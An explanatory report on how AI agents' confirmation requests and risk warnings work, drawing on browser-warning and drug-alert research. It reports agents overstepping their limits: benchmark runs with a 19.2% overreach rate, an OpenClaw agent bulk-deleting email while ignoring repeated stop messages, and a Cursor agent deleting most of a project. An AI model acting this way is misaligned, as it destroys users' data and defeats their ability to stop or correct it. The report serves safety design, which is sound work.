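# Risk disclosures and confirmation requests from AI agents: what makes people read and heed them

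## What a confirmation request is and how a warning is meant to work

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions in other software. While a chatbot answers a question with text, an agent can search a mailbox, run a command on a computer, buy a ticket or edit a file, then look at the result and choose its next step. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so many agents stop before certain actions and ask a person to allow or deny them. This is a confirmation request, which products often call a permission prompt. The risk disclosure is the part of the request that tells the person what the action could do and what could go wrong.

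A confirmation request is useful only if the person makes a decision when it appears, because a reflexive Yes adds delay without adding protection. The three main remedies designers have proposed are stronger warnings, fewer requests, and automated review, in which a second model allows or blocks actions in place of a person. Much of the evidence on these remedies comes from older research on computer security warnings, and much of the theory comes from even older work on labels for bottles and machines.

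In a hypothetical case, a project manager asks an agent to tidy her team's shared folder. The agent renames some documents, sorts others by year, and then finds 214 files that look like old duplicates. It is about to delete them permanently. They may all be rubbish, or a dozen may be the only copies of a colleague's work.

What the manager sees at this point depends on the product. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its agent for programmers, shows a typical request. The box has a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, a line stating that the command requires approval, and four options: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to automated review; no. The second option creates a standing rule, a decision made in advance about every later action of that kind. The example contains no risk disclosure, which hardly matters for a test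 suite. But if a request involving the 214 files used the same layout, the manager would see a brief description and a line of code, with no statement of the risk.

### Why agents ask

The manager asked for a tidy folder but didn't say whether tidying included deleting files. If the agent wrongly assumes it did and deletes some, this is overreach, an action that goes beyond the task the agent was given. Older software mostly avoids this problem because an administrator decides in advance what each program or user may do, whereas an agent gets much of its authority from instructions in ordinary language.

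*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents overreach when nothing stops them. The researchers collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the instruction, what counts as finishing, and which specific actions fall outside the instruction. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the fix, but it also posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account.

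Every task ran with four models, at two settings of reasoning effort, in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. In each run, the agent could take the forbidden action but also had a legitimate way to finish. Agents overreached in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. Competence did not prevent overreach, which occurred in 1,209 of the 6,327 completed runs. Extra reasoning barely changed the rate. On matched tasks, agents overreached less often in response to malicious text planted by an outsider (17.6%) than in response to ordinary pressures (23.5%), such as a vague instruction or a tempting item next to the one the user meant.

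The 19.2% rate of overreach that Zhang and colleagues report may well be higher than the rate in everyday use, because every task is based on a known case of overreach and puts the agent under some pressure to repeat it. The figure could also be too low, because it counts only the forbidden actions that the researchers had listed beforehand. The design therefore doesn't support their claim that someone who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised.

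Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The "user" was another language model instructed to refuse every out-of-scope proposal, so the test left out the fatigue, distraction and boredom that can affect a human user. Zhang and colleagues want studies with real people before anyone treats the link as causal.

### Telling an agent to ask, and making it wait

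In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, lost a large amount of email when an AI agent acted without her approval. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same approach had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a conversation to fit the amount of text the model can process. According to Yue's posts, reproduced on Willison's weblog (2026), her instruction was lost during compaction.

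The agent then began deleting in bulk. One of its commands carried the comment "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue sent four messages, starting with a question about what was going on and ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands. She had to run to the computer to stop it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that hundreds of emails were lost. A speaker at Mobile World Congress, a technology trade fair, later overstated the loss, telling the audience that the whole inbox had gone. Ahmed (2026) reported that remark in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, along with Yue's own verdict, "rookie mistake".

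Her mistake is easy to make because "the agent asks first" can describe two different arrangements. Yue had put a sentence into a conversation, where it competed with everything else the model had to read. The alternative is software outside the model that intercepts the action and holds it until someone answers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, draws the same lesson from the incident, that an instruction in plain language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. In Claude Code, the program, not the model, enforces the permission rules, so a sentence in the prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the program allows. Anthropic also warns users about a problem very close to Yue's. Under automated review, a limit stated in conversation can vanish when compaction removes the message, so users who want a hard guarantee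 need a rule that denies the action.

Even enforced rules have gaps. A Claude Code rule against `rm`, the standard delete command, matches the text of the command, so it can miss the same program invoked in another form. Limits on which files the agent can reach do not depend on that text. Lecture slides from UT Austin treat what the agent can touch and when it must ask as separate questions for any permission system.

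### How products ask now

Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents. The researchers gave each agent access to a test email account or a local folder where the product allowed it, and set it simple tasks under every available setting. They then withdrew access and checked whether the withdrawal had worked. They ran these tests in late May and early June 2026, and these products change quickly.

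| Agent | What the user could set | What Michael and Roesner saw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chatbot) | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes created an email draft without asking |
| Claude Cowork (desktop) | Permission to read or delete files in a folder, on request | No way to withdraw the permission inside the app |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of each action as it came up | Constant requests, with no way to approve in advance |
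| ChatGPT, agent mode (remote browser) | Nothing | It opened Gmail without asking |
| Codex (desktop) | Requests to the user, or automated review for a whole session | Automated review off by default, with no separate choice for each tool |

The Cowork result is closest to the shared-folder case. Its deletion request led users to expect that the permission would end when they began a new task, but the old session kept the permission and could use it again if someone reopened it. A manager who approved one clear-out might therefore have approved later ones in the same session, and the request would have misinformed her about this. The chatbot's behaviour is also troubling, because a user who picks "Needs approval" reasonably believes that nothing will happen without her, and Michael and Roesner found no way to switch off the hidden review except by cutting off the tool.

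Overall, they complain that commercial agents push people towards one of two extremes, either frequent requests or an automated reviewer that users can barely see or control. The research proposals have different faults. Twelve of the 21 try to spare users effort, for instance by letting them write rules in plain language or by predicting what they would want. Eleven express their rules in a formal notation, and twelve enforce them predictably, through ordinary code or the user's own decision. None does all three. Only six clearly let people change a permission after setting it, which most of the commercial products allow.

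A single product can handle the same deletion differently depending on a setting the manager may have chosen weeks ago. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the program would stop and ask before removing the 214 files. In the mode that accepts edits automatically, it runs ordinary delete commands inside the working folder without asking. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode, a second model reviews the command. By default, it blocks commands that would irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session, and the manager gets a notice that something was blocked.

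### The stages a warning has to pass

When the question does appear, several things have to go right before she answers it. Psychologists who study product warnings describe this process with the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, which Michael Wogalter and his co-workers proposed in 1999. In the model, a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver. Mayhorn and Wogalter (2010) set out the receiver's stages in *Preface to the Special Issue*. The receiver's attention switches to the warning and stays on it, and the later stages are comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, motivation and finally behaviour. So she has to notice the warning, read it, understand it, believe it and act on it. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) point out in *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* that any of these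 stages can be a bottleneck that stops the process.

A warning's design greatly affects whether people notice it. Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, reviewed the experiments and found that large bold print, strong contrast, colour, borders and symbols all help. Placing the warning close to the hazard in space and time also helps. In one experiment, 98% of participants noticed a warning on the file cabinet they were working with. A confirmation request has this advantage because it appears just before the deletion and blocks it until the person responds. However, the more often people see a warning, the less likely they are to notice it the next time. This weakening response is called habituation, and the response partly recovers after a break from the warning. If the manager has approved thirty similar boxes since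 lunch, they may see the next one only as something to close.

She may also notice the box but not read it. Long descriptions discourage people from reading, and people found information faster in a bulleted list of symptoms than in a paragraph. In the folder request, the number 214 might come at the end of a long file path, after she has stopped reading.

Then she has to understand the words. Wogalter and colleagues name four parts of an effective warning: a signal word such as DANGER, the hazard, the consequence, and an instruction for avoiding it. They prefer "Severe lung injury can result" to "You could be injured". The command `rm -r` followed by a path is exact, but most office workers don't understand it. A consequence statement describes what the action will do, for example "This permanently deletes 214 files for everyone who shares this folder". An instruction might be to open the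 list before approving. For symbols on physical warnings, the American standard requires 85% of the public to understand a symbol, and the international standard requires 67%.

She can understand the sentence without believing there is any danger. The agent has been right all afternoon, and familiarity with a product tends to make people think it less hazardous. People who have been injured by a product, or know someone who has, report more caution. Disbelief differs from habituation, because a considered belief that the requests are always harmless need not fade over a weekend. Whether she believes a warning also depends on how much she trusts its source. If the agent writes the description in the box, she is relying on its own account of the action she is supposed to check.

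Even if she believes the warning, she may not be motivated to act on it, since going through 214 files could take an hour and approving takes one key. If she does want to refuse, the behaviour can still fail because the box offers no list to inspect or she has already pressed Enter. Yue's messages stopped nothing, even though she was alert, informed and highly motivated.

C-HIP is more useful for finding where a warning fails than for predicting how many people will comply. Wogalter and colleagues concede that very few real-world warnings have been properly tested, and that researchers often settle for ratings or stated intentions because measuring compliance is costly or risky. The stages are also less orderly than the diagram suggests, since a familiar warning can bring the hazard to mind even when it gets little conscious attention. The model is harder to apply to agents because bleach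 is always corrosive, while many of the actions an agent asks about are harmless and wanted, so the right answer is Yes.

### How to tell whether it worked

Adherence means doing what a warning advises. Its opposite is clicking through, and the click-through rate is the share of displayed warnings that people dismiss to carry on. These terms suit a browser warning that advises people to leave a dangerous website better than they suit a confirmation request, which is often just a question with no recommended answer.

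Two other measures fit better. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden actions that reviewers approve, and it should be low. The legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless, wanted actions that they approve, and it should be high. Suppose the manager answers 50 requests, of which 5 are harmful. She approves 44 of the 45 harmless ones and 1 of the harmful ones, so her legitimate rate is 98% and her unsafe rate is 20%. A colleague given the same requests approves 40 of the harmless ones and all 5 harmful ones, so his rates are 89% and 100%. Both approved 45 of the 50 requests, so a high overall approval rate from a live product is hard to interpret on its own.

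Yan used measures similar to these two in an experiment on 113 people without software backgrounds, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which were overreach. "Overreach blocking" is the share of those seven that never ran, and "required-action completion" measures completion of the actions that the task needed. If a person answers every request, the unsafe approval rate is the share of overreach that was not blocked. Under standing rules, these two figures can differ because an "allow" rule lets a harmful action run without anyone looking at it.

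## The case for making warnings stronger

Designers who favour stronger warnings argue that people click through mainly because most warnings are badly made. Their best evidence comes from web browsers, which show warnings about malware (software that harms the computer), phishing (fake websites that collect passwords) and SSL errors. SSL encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website and uses a digital certificate to check that the website is the real one. When the check fails, an attacker may be intercepting the traffic or the site's owner may have forgotten to renew the certificate, and the browser usually can't distinguish between the two.

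### Warnings that interrupt

For most of the 2000s, researchers doubted that these warnings did much good. Edward Felten and Gary McGraw had joked that users would always prefer dancing pigs to security, and laboratory results seemed to support that view. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) describes a 2006 experiment in which 15 of 22 people quickly clicked through an SSL warning without reading it. Only one participant could later tell the researchers what was written in it.

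Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, found more mixed results. They recruited 60 people for what looked like a study of online shopping. Participants each bought a box of paper clips from Amazon and a cheap gadget from eBay with their own credit card. After each purchase, the experimenter posed as the shop in a phishing email, threatening to cancel the order unless the buyer followed a link. All but two people followed at least one link, and what they saw next depended on their browser.

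None of the 20 people who got Firefox's warning, which covered the page and demanded a choice, entered their details on the fake site. Internet Explorer's full-page warning also interrupted people, but 9 of the 20 who got it entered their details. Ten others got a passive warning from Internet Explorer, a small box that made no recommendation and could only be dismissed. Nine of them entered their details, as did nine of the ten people who got no warning. The passive box could take five seconds to appear, and if the person had started typing by then, the keystrokes dismissed it. Six of the ten missed it at least once this way.

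Familiarity may help explain the gap between the two interrupting warnings. Half of the Internet Explorer group said they had seen the warning before, compared with 4 of 20 in the Firefox group. Most of them were probably thinking of Internet Explorer's very similar page for certificate errors, which people had learned to dismiss. "Oh, I always ignore those," one participant said. Another reasoned that a page with a button for continuing "couldn't be that bad". Two people in this group never read the warning but were safe anyway. They closed the window, went back to the email and clicked the link again, repeating this four or five times before deciding that the site was broken. Egelman and colleagues describe this as failing safely, since the easiest way to get rid of the warning also kept people off the dangerous site.

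The participants had chosen their own browsers before the study, so Firefox users may already have been warier. The groups were similar in age, gender and time spent online, but they were small. The result for the passive box is easier to trust because the researchers watched people miss it.

SSL warnings did much worse in *Crying Wolf*, a 2009 laboratory study by Joshua Sunshine and colleagues. They asked 100 people to look up information on their bank's website and on a university library's. At the bank's site, 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 clicked through the warning. At the library's, 95% did so in Firefox 2 and 100% in Internet Explorer 7. Firefox 3 had a new warning that took several steps to get past, and its rates were 55% at the bank's site and 60% at the library's. So even the study that did most to establish the gloomy view of warnings found a large difference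 between designs. Some participants disliked the Firefox 3 warning so much that they asked to switch browsers.

Laboratory experiments also made people look more careless than they were. When other researchers repeated Sunshine's experiment, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In an earlier banking experiment, 53% of all participants clicked through an SSL warning, but only 36% of those logging in with their own passwords did.

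### Twenty-five million warnings

Akhawe and Felt studied how people responded to real warnings in Chrome and Firefox, rather than in a laboratory. They used statistics the browsers collect from people who agree to share them, covering 25,405,944 warnings, most of them in May and June 2013. The table shows how often people clicked through.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
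| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Only the result for Chrome's SSL warning fits the old view that users ignore all warnings. The Firefox SSL figure is the least reliable in the table because it comes from a small sample of people running a pre-release version. The malware and phishing figures are evidence that the warnings protected people. Both browsers used a Google list of dangerous sites with very few mistakes, so leaving was almost always the right choice. For SSL, nobody knew how many of the warnings were false alarms.

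Akhawe and Felt concluded that warnings can protect most people in practice, and that designers should not give up on users. They also looked for signs that people were thinking. Chrome's SSL warning included the specific fault in its main text, and click-through ranged from 57.4% for an expired certificate to 81.8% for one from an unrecognised issuer. In Firefox, the final dialog for adding an exception had a box, ticked by default, that made the exception permanent. People unticked it 21.3% of the time.

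The difference between faults is weaker evidence than it looks, because certificates from unrecognised issuers may turn up more often on sites that nobody worries about. Akhawe and Felt reject this explanation because the type of fault made little difference in Firefox, but their Firefox figures cover only people who had already started to add an exception. Of the people who clicked through Chrome's SSL warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds. They dismissed the most common fault fastest, as one would expect if repetition had made them pay less attention.

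Chrome users clicked through SSL warnings twice as often as Firefox users. Firefox required three clicks and Chrome only one, but this may not explain the gap, because Chrome users also clicked through more malware and phishing warnings, which took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox. The SSL warning pages also looked different, since Firefox's had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title. Chrome users couldn't open certain sensitive sites, such as PayPal, at all when the certificate failed, so Chrome's figures left out sites where people would probably have heeded a warning. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. Differences between the two groups of users probably explained only a few points.

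The remaining difference is that Firefox, by default, remembered an exception permanently, while Chrome showed the warning again on later visits. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a person who heeds the warning for one suspect site but visits another nine times. She makes the same two decisions in either browser, but her clickthrough rate differs. Firefox shows her two warnings and she clicks through one, a rate of 50%, while Chrome shows her ten and she clicks through nine, a rate of 90%.

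Weinberger and Felt (2016), in *A Week to Remember*, varied how long Chrome remembered a user's decision to proceed past a warning, from a single browser session to three months, and measured responses to 1.6 million warnings. Adherence ranged from 56% to 70% depending on the setting, a range wide enough to put Chrome either above or below Firefox. Comparing two agents' approval rates is unreliable for the same reason if only one of them offers "don't ask again".

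### The same browser with a different warning

Comparing different warnings within the same browser is a fairer test of design. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned Chrome users to the ordinary SSL warning or one of six alternatives, including a close copy of Firefox's. They recorded 130,754 showings over ten days in August 2013.

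People clicked through Chrome's ordinary warning 67.9% of the time and the copy of Firefox's warning 56.1% of the time. That difference of about 12 points is roughly a third of the gap between the two browsers' click-through rates. The copy lacked Firefox's final dialog, where about 15% of people turned back. If that dialog had worked equally well in Chrome, it would have lowered the rate by another 8 points, so the researchers attribute between a third and a half of the gap to design.

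Most of the features Felt and colleagues tested had little effect. The click-through rate was 68.9% when Chrome's warning showed a policeman and 66.5% when it showed a menacing criminal. Removing the human figure from the copy of Firefox's warning made no difference, nor did restyling it in Google's colours. The copy required two clicks, but 98% of people who made the first also made the second. By elimination, the researchers suspected that the copy's effect came from its text, layout or choice of default button.

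Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, then separated the text from the rest of the warning's design. They wrote a new warning in plain language, titled "Your connection is not private", with a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit card details. They also changed the layout, which had given equal weight to leaving and continuing. Leaving became a bright blue button, and continuing became a plain grey text link that appeared only after a click on "Advanced". They call this opinionated design, meaning that even someone who reads nothing can see which choice the designer recommends.

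In a randomised trial on pre-release versions of Chrome, 30.9% of people adhered to the old warning, 32.1% to a version with new text in the old layout, and 58.3% to a version with the new text in a new layout. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the layout, though the effect of the blue button can't be separated from that of hiding the other choice. The designers also tried a yellow background, which they had expected to signal danger better than grey, but adherence was five percentage points lower.

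After Google adopted the grey version, adherence among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. These figures cover more than 70 million warnings. No other result in this research is better evidence for stronger warnings, because one change to a page affected millions of decisions and the effect lasted even after people had time to get used to it.

### Following a warning without understanding it

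The same project failed at its designers' main goal, which was to help people understand the risk. They tested the text of five warnings in short surveys, collecting 7,537 answers. One question asked whether ignoring the error while checking your email might let malware onto the computer or let a hacker read the email. The correct answer is that a hacker might read the email. The share of people who chose it rose from 37.7% with Chrome's old text to 49.2% with the new text, about what random guessing would produce.

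Another question asked what a hacker might be able to see if someone ignored the error on a bank's website. Only 18% picked bank statements, the same share as with the old text. Most people picked "all of the above", which included documents on their own computer. The surveys showed only the finished page's words in a plain mock-up, and respondents were answering to get past a paywall. Even so, there is no sign that better understanding produced the rise in adherence.

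Seven years earlier, some of Egelman's shoppers had also heeded a warning while misunderstanding most of what had happened. Among those who heeded the warnings and left the fake sites, 32% believed that their orders would now be cancelled and still thought that Amazon or eBay had sent the emails.

A browser maker can accept that some people follow a warning without understanding it, because leaving a suspicious page is nearly always safe and they still benefit from doing so. Felt and her co-workers also hoped that low click-through rates would push website owners to fix their certificates. They acknowledge that they couldn't tell real attacks from false alarms in their data, so some of the extra people who turned back must have left legitimate websites.

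In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users when a real warning appeared, asking why they heeded or ignored it. Users gave many reasons, which depended on the situation. Reeder and colleagues found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, and concluded that further progress would mean clearing up many smaller misunderstandings.

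This partly supports the case for good design, since it suggests that people who click through modern warnings often have a reason. But surveys detect reflexes poorly, because someone who dismisses a warning in a second will usually come up with a reason when asked. The finding also suggests that another redesign is unlikely to help as much as the one in 2014, because no single fault remains to be fixed.

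### What carries over to agents

The manager whose agent asks to delete 214 files may see confirmation boxes far more often than people see browser warnings. Most Chrome users saw one SSL warning a month or fewer, according to Felt and colleagues (2015), who used this to argue that novelty alone did not explain their result. Because those warnings were so rare, the result is limited evidence about a box that appears thirty times in an afternoon. For frequent dialogs, designers have tried methods such as polymorphic warnings, which change appearance each time, and attractors, which draw the eye to the key information or delay the risky button.

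Because so many of an agent's requests concern harmless actions, they are more like SSL warnings than malware warnings. Weinberger and Felt believe that SSL warnings are false alarms far more often than signs of an attack. People also ignored SSL warnings the most. Leaving a web page usually delays a person by a few seconds, but refusing an agent's request stops work that the person asked for.

Several lessons hold despite these differences. Before a serious action, the agent has to stop and wait for an answer. If it only mentions the deletion in a scrolling activity log, the manager may miss it because she is typing somewhere else, which was also the weakness of Internet Explorer's passive box. Her keystrokes shouldn't be able to answer the request by accident. If she closes the box or ignores it, the files should stay where they are. This is Egelman's principle of failing safely, and it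 matters more for an agent because an agent can keep working while nobody is looking.

Serious requests should also look different from routine ones. Internet Explorer's phishing warning was less effective because it resembled a page people had learned to dismiss. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues raise the possibility that habituation to ordinary notifications spreads to security warnings in general. If Claude Code asks for approval of a permanent deletion in the same box it uses for a test run, the manager has little reason to slow down.

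The important facts belong in the warning's main text. People clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button in only 1.6% of SSL warnings, and no one in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details". If the number 214 and the word "permanently" are behind a link, almost nobody will see them. In the 2014 experiment, 98% of people who made the first click also made the second, so adding a second box that only asks "Are you sure?" is unlikely to help. Firefox's more detailed dialog stopped about 15%, so an extra step may work better when it gives people something to consider.

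The manager knows her team's folder, so she may recognise at once that some of the "duplicates" are a colleague's only copies. By contrast, few people in the browser studies could have judged a certificate, however clearly the warning explained it. Low comprehension of SSL warnings therefore doesn't prove that people can't understand an agent's request. But the 2015 text was about as plain as such a text can be, so a designer can't count on plain language alone to make people understand.

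### Whether the box should favour No

Opinionated design is harder to justify for agents, because the designer often doesn't know which answer is right. Browser researchers faced a similar problem with false alarms, and Akhawe and Felt describe two views of it. On one view, a warning should turn people back every time, so the ideal click-through rate is 0%. On the other, it should give people enough information to recognise a false alarm and continue, so the ideal is 100%. Browser makers could accept the first view, but it would be absurd for agents, because a product that turned down every harmless action would have a legitimate approval rate of zero and do no work.

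A redesign that makes people more likely to say No to any request blocks wanted actions as well as harmful ones. Of the manager's 50 requests, 5 are harmful. Suppose that a redesign cuts approvals of harmful and harmless requests alike from 69% to 42%, the overall drop in the Chrome trial. About 1.4 fewer harmful actions would go through, and so would about 12 fewer wanted ones. The browser percentages can't be expected to apply to agents, but any redesign that lowers both approval rates equally would block nine wanted actions for every harmful one, because the manager gets nine harmless requests for every harmful one.

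In general, let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *H* the cost of approving a harmful action and *C* the cost of refusing a harmless one. An even push towards refusal is worthwhile only if

*H* / *C* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

If 5 in 50 requests are harmful, favouring No makes sense only when a wrong approval does more than nine times as much harm as a wrong refusal. If only one in a thousand is harmful, a wrong approval has to do more than 999 times as much harm. Permanently deleting a colleague's only copy of a year's work could meet even that threshold, since a wrong refusal wastes perhaps a minute on asking the agent again. Running a test suite would fall far short. So the design should favour No for actions that are severe and hard to undo, and should leave the choice neutral, or not ask at all, for the rest.

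A design that favours No everywhere may also lead people to avoid the prompts altogether. Sunshine's participants wanted to change browsers when the warning became too tiresome. In Claude Code, the dialog itself lets people avoid later prompts by setting a standing rule or switching to automated review. Someone tired of dialogs that make it hard to approve harmless commands could easily choose one of these options and end up with less protection than before.

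The prominent button could also be a safer way of doing the job. For the 214 files, it could move them to a folder from which anyone can restore them for a month, with permanent deletion as a less visible choice. The manager would get her tidy folder, and if she pressed the button without reading, the worst outcome would be some extra work next week. Opinionated design worked so well in Chrome because following the recommendation blindly did little harm, and this change would restore that condition. The browser experiments offered only leaving or continuing, so we can only guess how people would respond to a middle option.

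Browser permission prompts are closer to an agent's requests than any of these warnings are. Websites use them to ask to access a person's location or send notifications, and these requests can also be legitimate. Harbach (2024) points out that developers can show such a prompt at any time, even while the page is still loading. Browser makers have responded by limiting when sites may ask. Firefox, for instance, lets a site request notification permission only within five seconds of the user interacting with the page.

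## The case for asking less often

Firefox's five-second rule reduces the number of requests without changing their wording. The rationale for such limits is that attention is scarce, and every needless request uses up some of the attention a person will need for a serious one. Better design doesn't solve this problem, because a manager who gets thirty well-written requests in an afternoon still has to read them all.

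### What a needless request costs

Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people were rational to ignore security advice, because following it would burden them more than the attacks did. Many security experts at the time thought people ignored the advice because they were lazy or didn't understand the danger.

Herley gave the example of an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clean up. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes a year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes more than a second a day to follow therefore uses more time than it saves, even if it stops the attack completely. More generally, if advice lowers the yearly chance of harm by Δ*p* and the size of the harm is *H*, the advice is worth following only if the yearly effort is less than Δ*p* × *H*. Herley complained that experts checked only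 whether advice reduced risk at all, and treated people's time as free. He valued one hour from every adult then online in the United States at $2.6 billion, based on twice the minimum wage.

He applied the same reasoning to certificate warnings. He knew of no evidence that one had ever saved anybody from harm, and concluded that practically all of them were false alarms. The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, since people who turn back from a real attack usually never learn that it was real. But his reasoning explains why a sensible person might click through a warning.

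The same calculation gives a more favorable result for confirmation requests. In an experiment by Yan, people who had to approve every action spent about 8 seconds on each, so 200 requests would take about 26 minutes. If every session of 200 actions contains one dangerous action, and the person always stops it, the requests are worth the time whenever the mistake would have taken more than 26 minutes to fix. Redoing a colleague's work after deleting the only copies would take far longer. If only one session in a hundred contains a dangerous action, the mistake would have to take about 44 hours to fix. Banks refunded most of the fraud losses that Herley wrote about, but no one reimburses people for deleted folders. The time spent on requests is therefore a weak reason by itself to stop asking about serious actions.

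The stronger reason is that the person may not stop the dangerous action, because the other 199 requests have used up her attention. Böhme and Grossklags (2011), in *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, describe each false alarm or unnecessary interaction as a negative externality, a harm to someone other than whoever caused it. Here, the harm is that the person has less attention left for everything else. They outline a "lump-of-attention model" and argue that poor incentives lead designers to use too much of users' attention. Herley compares the result to villagers overgrazing a common pasture, where each additional animal makes sense to its owner.

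This could easily happen inside an agent. A developer who adds a confirmation before every file rename gains a little safety and some protection from blame if things go wrong. But an hour later, the manager may be less likely to read the box about 214 deletions. The company that makes the agent can limit requests across the whole session, and has reason to because too many make its own later ones less effective, but it can't control the other programs on her screen.

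If attention does work like this, people should judge the remaining requests better once the needless ones are gone. That prediction is harder to confirm than the time that requests take up.

### Too many requests, and too vague

Some people respond to constant requests by turning them off. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described working attacks or flaws not yet shown to cause harm. The user's review of requests played a part in 105 reports. Eighty involved automatic approval, as in "YOLO mode", a setting that lets the agent do everything without asking. In 31, including a few of those 80, the request gave the user too little information to judge it.

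Zhong and colleagues believe that people accept the risk of YOLO mode because the alternative is answering hundreds of requests in a session. In a case much like the manager's, a user of Cursor, a programming tool, turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Reading vague requests more carefully may not help if they show a command and leave the user to work out what it would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. In another case, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and Codex asked for approval to run a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and then searched for the result.

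Of the losses from mistakes like these, 40% were partly or wholly permanent, counting only cases where the report made clear whether the user could recover.

These reports come from people who had trouble and posted about it, so they can't be used to estimate how often a request prevented harm. The user's review also wasn't the most common problem. The model's own errors contributed to 168 reports, and failures in the software around it to 218. The reports are more useful for deciding which designs to compare. If users turn off the requests from an agent that asks about everything, designers should compare an agent that makes a few requests with one that makes none.

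### What a filter can and can't do

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session and one is dangerous. (The figures in this example are invented.) If the agent asks about every action, 199 requests are needless. Now suppose the agent asks only about actions flagged by a filter, such as a set of rules or a second model, and the filter flags 90% of dangerous actions and 3% of safe ones.

| | Ask about every action | Ask about flagged actions |
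|---|---|---|
| Requests in the session | 200 | about 7 |
| Needless requests | 199 | about 6 |
| Share of requests that concern real danger | 0.5% | about 13% |
| Chance that the dangerous action runs without a request | 0% | 10% |

The 7 requests come from 0.9 × 1 for the dangerous action plus 0.03 × 199 for the safe ones, a total of 6.87. Dividing 0.9 by 6.87 gives the 13%.

A filter also makes strong warnings easier to justify. When the agent asks about everything, pushing people towards No is justified under the earlier formula only if a wrong approval does more than 199 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. After filtering, that threshold falls to between 6 and 7 times. People might also accept seven boxes in a session that make approval difficult, though they would not tolerate 200.

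The price is the one dangerous action in ten that nobody sees. Whether the trade improves safety depends on how people answer. Let *u* be the unsafe approval rate when the agent asks about everything, *v* the rate when it asks only about flagged actions, and *r* the share of dangerous actions that the filter flags. With the filter, a dangerous action gets through if the filter misses it or if the person approves it, so the filter is safer only if

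(1 − *r*) + *r* × *v* < *u*

The filter helps most when people have stopped reading the requests. With *r* at 90%, someone who approves 40% of dangerous actions when asked about everything would have to approve only about 33% of those they are still asked about for the filter to break even. Someone who already catches more than 90% of dangerous actions will catch fewer with the filter, because it lets 10% through without asking.

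Any filter can achieve less when dangerous actions are rare. If only one action in 2,000 is dangerous, the same filter still produces about six requests per 200 actions, but only 1.5% of them concern real danger. Most people would then go many sessions without seeing a request that mattered.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

Doctors have faced this problem for decades. When a doctor orders a medicine on a computer, the software checks it against the patient's other drugs and displays an alert if two of them interact badly. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same checking service. Only one of them varied how it presented alerts according to severity. The study covered 71,350 alerts from a year beginning in February 2004.

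Doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the hospital that sorted them by severity and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%. The first hospital made those alerts hard stops, which doctors couldn't override, so its 100% doesn't measure whether doctors paid attention.

The moderate alerts are a fairer comparison, and compliance with them was again 29% with sorting and 10% without. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide on the same comparison, attributes the difference to less fatigue, because the sorted system interrupted doctors less often. That is plausible, but the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and sorting also changed how the alerts looked.

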